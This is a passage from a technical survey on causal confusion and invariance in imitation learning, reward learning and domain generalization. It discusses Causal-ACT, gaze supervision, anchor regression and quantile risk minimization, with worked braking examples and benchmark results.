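*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares designed variation with a search over causal graphs. A simulated robot has to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. The basic training scenes also contain six irrelevant cubes, always in the same colours and positions, which are removed in the test scenes. The standard imitator, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), succeeds 89% of the time with the extra cubes but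 23% without them.

Chen and colleagues' method, Causal-ACT, combines ACT with the policy-execution version of de Haan and colleagues' search. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained ACT on demonstrations in which the extra cubes varied in colour, position and number (from one to six). The middle column below follows from their sampling formula.

| Training | Scenes with only one or two extra cubes | Success with no extra cubes |
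|---|---|---|
| ACT, six fixed cubes | 0% | 23% |
| ACT, always six cubes, varied colours and positions | 0% | 34% |
| ACT, varied cubes, mostly five or six | 0.1% | 48% |
| ACT, varied cubes, fewer scenes with small numbers | 2% | 61% |
| ACT, every number from one to six equally likely | 33% | 91% |
| Causal-ACT, six fixed cubes | 0% | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, features chosen at random | 0% | 48% |

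(Their text gives 88% for Causal-ACT, but both of their tables give 82%.)

Varying the colours and positions of six extra cubes did little to prepare the robot for a scene without them. Varying the number of cubes worked much better, even though every training scene had at least one extra cube. This supports the advice to vary what will change in use, but the designer has to anticipate that change and collect new demonstrations.

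Causal-ACT used no new demonstrations and came close to the best designed variation, but there are reasons to doubt that it found the causes. Its image encoder produces 153,600 features, and Chen and colleagues ran only 50 episodes to choose among them, which gives too few scores to determine a separate weight for each feature. Choosing features at random raised success from 23% to 48%, about two-fifths of the total improvement, so much of the benefit probably comes from training with randomly missing features.

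Where those 50 episodes took place also matters, but Chen and colleagues don't specify it. In the brake-light example, running the imitator is itself an intervention, because the light starts to follow the imitator's actions. Running a robot next to six fixed cubes doesn't move the cubes, so an imitator that relies on them can still score well. If the episodes took place without the cubes, the search could detect that reliance, but it would also have used information about the test scenes that ACT didn't have.

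Chen and colleagues argue that the features don't need to be disentangled. They prove that the expert's action is a well-defined function of its direct causes even when the observations influence one another. But choosing whole features requires a network's features to represent those causes separately from the extra cubes, and the proof doesn't show that they do.

### Choosing the next environment for the expert

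In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer can vary the dynamics as well as the appearance. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), the learner repeatedly selects an environment, observes the expert there and uses the result to choose the next one. It aims to pick environments in which the reward functions that still fit the data predict different behaviour.

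The earlier example with two cities shows how much the choice can matter. In the busy city, it was impossible to tell a driver who likes free roads from one who dislikes them. In the more informative version of the quiet city, it took about 30 decisions. In the city with a bypass, where the two drivers would turn off 79% and 4% of the time, four decisions are enough to keep the chance of error below 5% for either driver.

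With environment design, whether the demonstrations vary enough depends less on chance. But the expert needs time to learn how each chosen environment works, and has to demonstrate again in each one. The analyst still has to assume that the reward stays the same and that the model of how the expert chooses is correct.

### Recording where the expert looks

Experts can also provide information without changing the environment. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) record where people look while they play Atari games or drive in a simulator. They turn the gaze positions from the current and neighbouring frames into a heat map. During training, they penalise the network when the parts of the image that activate it most differ from this map, which pushes it to attend to the same places as the expert. The trained imitator doesn't need an eye tracker.

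The method assumes that changes in irrelevant features don't affect the expert's gaze. If that is true, and the network encodes only what can be worked out from the gaze map, its actions won't depend on those features either. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts do get distracted, and that a network that always takes the same action would also satisfy their definition of robustness. A network that encoded only the gaze would be of little use, because a driver may look at a traffic light whether it is red or green, and the network must also encode the light's colour. The practical method therefore lets the network encode more than the gaze, so the proof no longer applies to it.

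The study collected 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games and tested two versions of each game, one of which displayed the previous action on the screen. Compared with behaviour cloning, the gaze penalty improved scores by an average of 13% in the normal games and 27% in the games with the misleading display. The larger gain with the misleading display suggests that gaze helps against spurious features. But in 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained imitator still scored lower with that display than plain behaviour cloning did without it.

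Comparing the gaze penalty with OREO, which randomly hides whole objects during training and uses no gaze, shows how much of the benefit depends on gaze. OREO also gained 13% in the normal games, but only 11% with the misleading display. Combining OREO with the gaze penalty raised the gains to 22% and 29%. In the driving simulator, the gaze penalty improved the driving score over behaviour cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones, although Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one model per method.

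Gaze recordings can replace variation between experts, but they have to be made during the demonstration, which is difficult outside a laboratory. In two of the games, using gaze for only 20% of the data still worked reasonably well, so not every demonstration needs a gaze recording. The approach still assumes that experts look at what causes their actions, but drivers check the speedometer without braking because of it, and they react to horns and to movement at the edge of their vision. Gaze also shows only which part of the image the expert looked at, not which property of that part mattered. Banayeeanzade and colleagues add that their method doesn't address imitators that infer the previous action from a sequence of frames.

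### Asking for reasons

People can say in words which property mattered to them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), applies this to preference data, in which a person compares two recordings of behaviour and picks the better one. Each choice gives at most one bit of information. Tien and colleagues (2023) reported that rewards learned from preferences often rely on irrelevant features that happen to accompany the preferred behaviour. For example, if a person always prefers a robot picking up a large red box to one picking up a small blue box, the learned reward may favour red even if only size mattered.

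Hwang and colleagues also ask for the reason behind a preference, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of learned features. The method splits the reward for each recording into a part along that direction and a remainder, then trains the first part to explain the preference. The stricter of its two versions also penalizes differences between the two recordings' remainders.

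Suppose the features are (size, colour) and the reward is their sum. The large red box, (2, 1), scores 3 and the small blue box, (1, −1), scores 0, which is consistent with the preference. But the same reward ranks a small red box, (1, 1), above a large blue box, (2, −1), by 2 to 1, which is the wrong order. If the stated reason points along size, the remainders in the original comparison are 1 and −1. The penalty is the square of their difference, 4, and training reduces it by removing colour from the reward.

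The example assumes that the size direction measures size. In training data where large boxes are always red, a network could encode colour along the direction labelled "large" and fit just as well. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, however, the larger cube was red for picking and pulling but blue for pushing and placing, so a direction that encoded only redness couldn't fit all four tasks. The tasks act rather like environments in which the spurious relation reverses, and the shared reason specifies what should stay the same across them. A flexible network might still infer the task from the robot's movements and switch which colour it encodes as "large". So stated reasons may work best alongside suitable variation in the data, rather than as a substitute for it.

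Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy in ranking recordings after such shifts, and up to twice their performance when a robot used the learned reward on a new task. They generated the coloured-cube comparisons by pairing behaviour from programs trained to handle the larger cube with behaviour from programs trained to handle the smaller one, so they knew the correct reason. Asking a person for a short reason takes little more effort than asking only for a preference, but the stated reason may not be the real one. A driver may sincerely say that he braked for a pedestrian when he was reacting to the brake lights ahead, and the method would then train the reward to depend on the wrong feature.

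## How much invariance should a learned model aim for?

Good data and a cooperative expert can show which features are spurious, but someone still has to decide how strongly the model should avoid them. In the braking example, we have treated the rule that uses only closing speed as right, which it is if the gauge could go wrong by any amount. If the gauge can only get somewhat worse, a rule that gives it a little weight has a smaller error in every car.

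Consider the rules (1 − w)x + wz, where w is the weight on the gauge. The driver's noise ε has variance 1, as before, and τ² is the variance of the gauge's error in a particular car. The rule's mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + w²τ².

The first term is the part of the driver's noise that the rule fails to predict, and the second is the gauge error that enters its prediction. If τ² can be as high as T, the error is largest at τ² = T, and the weight w = 1/(1 + T) minimises this maximum error.

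| Highest τ² the rule is designed for | Weight on gauge | Error at τ² = 1 | at 3 | at 9 | at 100 | Beats x alone until τ² passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 25.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 6.81 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.81 | 19 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The first row is the pooled rule from the first driver's recordings, and it beats x alone until τ² passes 3. In general, a rule designed for T beats x alone until τ² passes 2T + 1, so the analyst can underestimate the noise by a factor of two and still do better than with x alone. The best weight falls to zero only when τ² has no upper limit.

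The same formula covers a constant offset if we read τ² as the gauge's mean squared error, so a gauge that reads ten units too high has a τ² of 101. The formula doesn't cover a disconnected gauge, which gives an error of 1 + w². Any weight on that gauge is worse than none, though a weight of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the error.

### Setting the bound with anchor regression

Some methods let the analyst choose this bound explicitly. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use a variable called an anchor, which nothing else in the model influences. For expert data, it could be the car or the driver that each row came from. The method looks for the linear rule that minimises

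E[(error − average error in its environment)²] + γ · E[(average error in its environment)²].

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is the same as pooled training. A larger γ pushes the average error towards zero in each environment.

Suppose the gauges read one unit too high in half the cars and one unit too low in the other half, and all variances are 1. The objective is then (1 − w)² + w² + γw², and the best weight is 1/(2 + γ). This is the earlier formula with T = 1 + γ. Setting γ = 8 gives a weight of 0.1, which is the best choice if future gauges may be off by up to √8, or about 2.8 units.

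Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this for linear models in general. Their objective equals the largest error possible when future shifts go in the same directions as those in training and are at most √γ times as large. For Gaussian data, γ also sets a quantile of the error across anchor values. With γ = 3.84, for example, the method minimises the 95th percentile.

One of their examples shows that both pooled training and the causal rule can be poor choices. In a driving version, the log lacks the brake lights further ahead, u, and A is 1 on one road and −1 on the other:

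x = A + u + ν

a = x + 2u + ε

u and all the noise terms have variance 1. The causal slope is 1, the pooled slope is 1.67, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives a slope of 1.29. The table shows the error on a new road that shifts closing speed by t.

| Rule | t = 1 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pooled, 1.67x | 3.7 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| anchor regression with γ = 5, 1.29x | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
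| causal, x | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the hidden brake lights shift instead, the causal rule does worse than the pooled one at every shift size t. Its error is 5 + 4t², compared with about 3.2 + 1.8t² for the pooled rule. A causal rule protects against changes in the variables it uses, but it doesn't protect against changes in variables that the expert saw and the log doesn't record.

Unlike ICP and IRM, anchor regression also allows the anchor to affect the action directly. If some drivers press the pedal harder by a constant amount, the guarantee still holds and extends to future drivers who differ in the same way, although the rule may no longer be causal. The model does not cover a driver who responds twice as strongly to closing speed, because that changes a slope.

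The penalty depends only on differences in averages. In the original braking example, the drivers differ in their variances, but every average is zero. The penalty is therefore zero for every rule, and anchor regression returns the pooled rule for any γ.

The analyst can also check whether the choice of γ matters. If γ = 0 and a very large γ lead to the same rule, so does every value in between. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the coefficients are then causal under some further conditions. One is that the anchor shifts every recorded variable. It doesn't in the braking example, so the agreement there doesn't show that the coefficients are causal.

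Gu and colleagues propose a similar compromise alongside their NP-hardness proof. Their relaxed method avoids the exhaustive search and balances predictive power against robustness, so the analyst can aim for something between pooled training and full invariance.

### Protecting a chosen share of environments

An analyst who can't name a bound may still have recordings from many cars. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that such recordings come from a random sample of the environments where the machine will work. Each rule then has a distribution of errors across environments. Their method picks the rule whose distribution has the lowest α-quantile, the level that the error stays below in a fraction α of environments. At α = 0.5 this is the error in a typical environment, and at α = 1 it is the worst error.

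In the braking example, a rule's error rises with τ², so the α-quantile of the error occurs at the α-quantile of τ². If 90% of cars have a τ² of 3 or less, choosing α = 0.9 gives a weight of 0.25. The analyst chooses α, the share of cars to protect, and gets T from the recordings.

A high quantile is hard to estimate from a few environments, so the method smooths the training errors into a curve whose tail extends beyond the largest of them. The tail is longer when the errors vary more between environments, so as α approaches 1, training favours rules with equal errors in every environment. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this recovers the causal rule in linear models, provided that the environments differ enough and the causal rule has the same error in each of them. To recover the causal rule, the method therefore needs drivers to be equally steady across environments, as ICP does.

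In a simulation with 1,000 environments and the same structure as the braking example, the model trained with each value of α had the lowest error at that quantile. The weight on the spurious feature shrank towards zero as α approached 1. With fewer environments, the estimated quantiles were less accurate.

They also trained networks to identify species in wildlife photographs from 243 camera traps, then tested them on photographs from 48 others. The table gives the average loss and three quantiles across the test cameras.

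| Method | Average | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pooled training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 6.95 |
| quantile method, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 |
| quantile method, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 |

IRM did worse than pooled training on average and also on the hardest cameras, where invariance should help most. The quantile method did better on both, which is more than its theory guarantees. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may not be representative. Results on a dataset of molecules were closer to what one would expect. Pooled training had the lowest average loss, 0.051 against 0.053 for the quantile method with α = 0.99, but its worst loss was higher, 16.0 against 7.2.

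α has its stated meaning only if the environments are a random sample. Eastwood and colleagues give the example of training a medical system on data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals and then deploying it in all US hospitals. A fleet operator could also choose drivers at random, but expert datasets often come from people who volunteered or scored best.

### Shifts that no recording contains

Anchor regression can protect against larger versions of the shifts in the recordings, but not against shifts in new directions. The quantile method assumes that future environments come from the same source as past ones. Kostin and colleagues, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025), study what guarantees are possible when future shifts go in directions absent from the training environments. Several causal models may then fit the training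 data equally well but imply different errors after the shift. They look for the prediction rule with the smallest worst-case error across all the models that fit.

The earlier example with hidden brake lights shows how this works. There x = u + ν and a = x + u + ε, all variances are 1, and the log shows a slope of 1.5. Suppose the recordings come from flat roads, but the machine will also drive downhill, where closing speed is 4 units higher and the brake lights ahead are unaffected. Let β be the driver's real response to closing speed. The recordings don't determine β, because part of the slope of 1.5 may come from u. If the machine uses the slope b, its error on the hill is

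1.5 + 2(b − 1.5)² + 16(β − b)².

Suppose the analyst can argue that β is between 1 and 1.5. The worst-case error is then 5.5 for the pooled slope of 1.5 and 6.0 for a slope of 1. A slope of 1.25 is neither the pooled rule nor the true causal one, but its worst-case error is only 2.6. That error still grows without limit as the hills get steeper. Recordings from a single hill would determine β, and the rule βx would then have the same error on every hill.

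Kostin and colleagues derive the best rule for linear models and show that the ranking of robust methods changes drastically when the training data do not determine the answer. They prove the rule is optimal only in the linear case, but their experiments on real data suggest that it may also outperform other invariance methods in more realistic settings.

### Does aiming for the causes help on real data?

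According to the first table in this section, models using every feature should usually beat models using only the causes if most real shifts are moderate. Results from large comparisons mostly match this prediction. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven datasets that each contain several environments, and found that carefully implemented pooled training performed as well as the best of the specialised methods. Eastwood and colleagues later reported average accuracies on five DomainBed datasets of 63.3% for pooled training, 61.6% for IRM and 64.1% for the quantile method.

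Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested causal features directly. They took 16 prediction tasks from data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and used published research to sort the features. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A broader set, "arguably causal", added features that plausibly affect the target. For predicting diabetes, 4 of the 25 features, including education and past smoking, were causal, and 17 were arguably causal. They marked others, such as high blood pressure, as effects of diabetes.

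In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new environments, within statistical error. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. Using only causal features also didn't reduce the drop in accuracy in new environments. In all five tasks whose features included known effects of the target, adding these effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments.

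IRM and four other causal methods never improved on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal features, in the eight tasks with enough environments to use them. ICP found causes in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results.

Nastl and Hardt tuned every method by its accuracy on familiar environments, which makes any benefit of an invariance penalty hard to detect. But this objection doesn't affect their main result, which compares sets of features and doesn't depend on a penalty. They conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, without claiming to contradict the theory itself. They also say that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where these methods succeed.

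In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the "causal" features were often the unstable ones. In the income prediction task, for example, place of birth and race were among the features whose relation to income changed most between environments, while for many non-causal features it hardly changed. They infer that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that hidden causes distorted the relations. This explains the result well, but someone with expert data faces the same risk of hidden causes and usually has less published research to consult.

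Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the model with all features performs better if the relations stay the same, and the causal model performs better if the relation between the non-causal features and the target reverses. However, in their printed equation, the "non-causal" features help produce the target. Strictly, then, the simulation shows the danger of relying on any feature whose relation to the target is unstable, whether or not that feature is a cause.

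A second reply, which Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that many popular benchmarks don't contain the shifts that would make spurious features harmful. On those benchmarks, models that are more accurate in training are also more accurate in testing, and pooled training looks best. In the braking example, this is like testing the gauge only in cars where τ² is below 3. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen also objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use.

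Average accuracy can also hide the harm. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher training-environment accuracy do worse. They found such groups, some of which covered more than half of the test set. A search like this would find some such groups by chance, but groups this large, whose members are also similar in meaning, are harder to attribute to chance.

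*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues for a distinction that could reconcile the results. Invariance methods, it argues, suit data in which the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as colour does in the coloured digits, while DomainBed's shifts are more complex and subtle, which weakens the conditions these methods need. Even on one version of the coloured digits, the benefit was small. IRM reached 72% accuracy in the test environment with 500 training examples, compared with 69% for pooled training, and 91% with 2,000 examples, compared with 90%. In the version that Eastwood and colleagues used, the relation between colour and label reverses in testing. Pooled training scored 28% there, while IRM scored 70% and the quantile method 71%, provided that both started from a network already trained in the ordinary way.

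The evidence against aiming for the causes therefore applies mainly to problems with moderate shifts. Imitation can be different because the machine's own actions change what it observes. Predicting diabetes doesn't change a patient's blood pressure, but in the earlier brake-light example, the spurious relation fails every time the machine drives. For features that the machine's actions affect, it makes sense to aim much closer to full invariance than these benchmarks suggest.

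### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The parameters γ and α can be interpreted in terms of future conditions, but λ, the weight of an invariance penalty, cannot. The effect of a given λ even depends on the units of measurement. With squared error, measuring pedal force in units ten times smaller multiplies the error by 100 and the IRM penalty by 10,000, so the same λ gives the penalty 100 times as much weight relative to the error. A value that worked in one study is therefore a poor guide for another.

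Analysts usually set parameters like λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-back rows. But held-back rows from the same experts contain the same spurious relations. Suppose ten drivers follow the same rule, nine of their gauges have a τ² of 1, and the tenth has a τ² of 11. Pooled training gives the gauge a weight of 1/3, and the resulting rule has an average error of 0.67, compared with 1 for the causal rule. This is the lowest average error of any linear rule in these ten cars, so choosing λ by its error on held-back rows would lead to λ = 0.

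One response is to use a stronger penalty than the held-back rows suggest. *Causal Regularization* (2019) recommends this for anyone who wants a causal model, but bases the advice on assumptions it calls oversimplified.

Choosing λ by results in the test environment would avoid the bias towards zero, but the machine has to work in environments nobody has recorded yet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns about leaks of test information and notes that the standard definition of the problem doesn't cover pretrained networks, which may already have learned from similar data. Choosing λ by the true reward, as Ovinnikov and colleagues seem to have done, isn't possible in a real application either. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method as incomplete if it has no strategy for making such choices.

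With several experts, an analyst can leave out one at a time, train on the others with each value of λ, and test on the expert left out. The λ chosen depends on how the analyst combines the scores. In the ten-car example, pooled training has an average error of 0.81 on the cars left out and a worst error of 3, on the car with the bad gauge. The causal rule's average and worst errors are both 1. The average favours a small λ because pooled training minimises the average error across cars, and a car left out is typically like the rest. An analyst who wants protection against unusual cars has to use the worst score or a high quantile.

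That takes many experts. A random sample of ten drivers has a 35% chance of including nobody from the worst tenth of the fleet. A 95% chance of including at least one requires 29 drivers, or 59 for the worst twentieth. The model may also do badly on the held-out expert because that expert follows a different rule, in which case raising λ may remove a real cause. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that measures of conditional independence picked better models than validation accuracy did, but any such measure depends on an assumption about which relations stay the same.

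The alternative is to state a bound on future shifts, for example by asking a mechanic how inaccurate a gauge can become. A bound can cover events that no recorded expert experienced, and setting it too high is safer than setting it too low. If the real τ² is 1 and the analyst plans for 9, the error is 0.82 instead of the achievable 0.5. If the real τ² is 9 and the analyst plans for 1, the error is 2.5 instead of the achievable 0.9. A bound that is too high never makes the error exceed that of the causal rule, but one that is too low can make the error arbitrarily large.

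Stated bounds work for features that someone can name and measure. A mechanic can describe how a gauge fails, but nobody can say how much the texture of a camera image might change. A bound on the gauge also doesn't directly determine λ.

To turn the stated bound into a value of λ, the analyst can take recordings of an expert left out of training, add noise to the gauge readings up to that bound, and choose the λ with the lowest error on the altered recordings. In the braking example, with a bound of 9, rules that put a weight near 0.1 on the gauge do best on this test. The test doesn't require unusual cars in the dataset, but it assumes that the driver would have braked the same way whatever the gauge showed.
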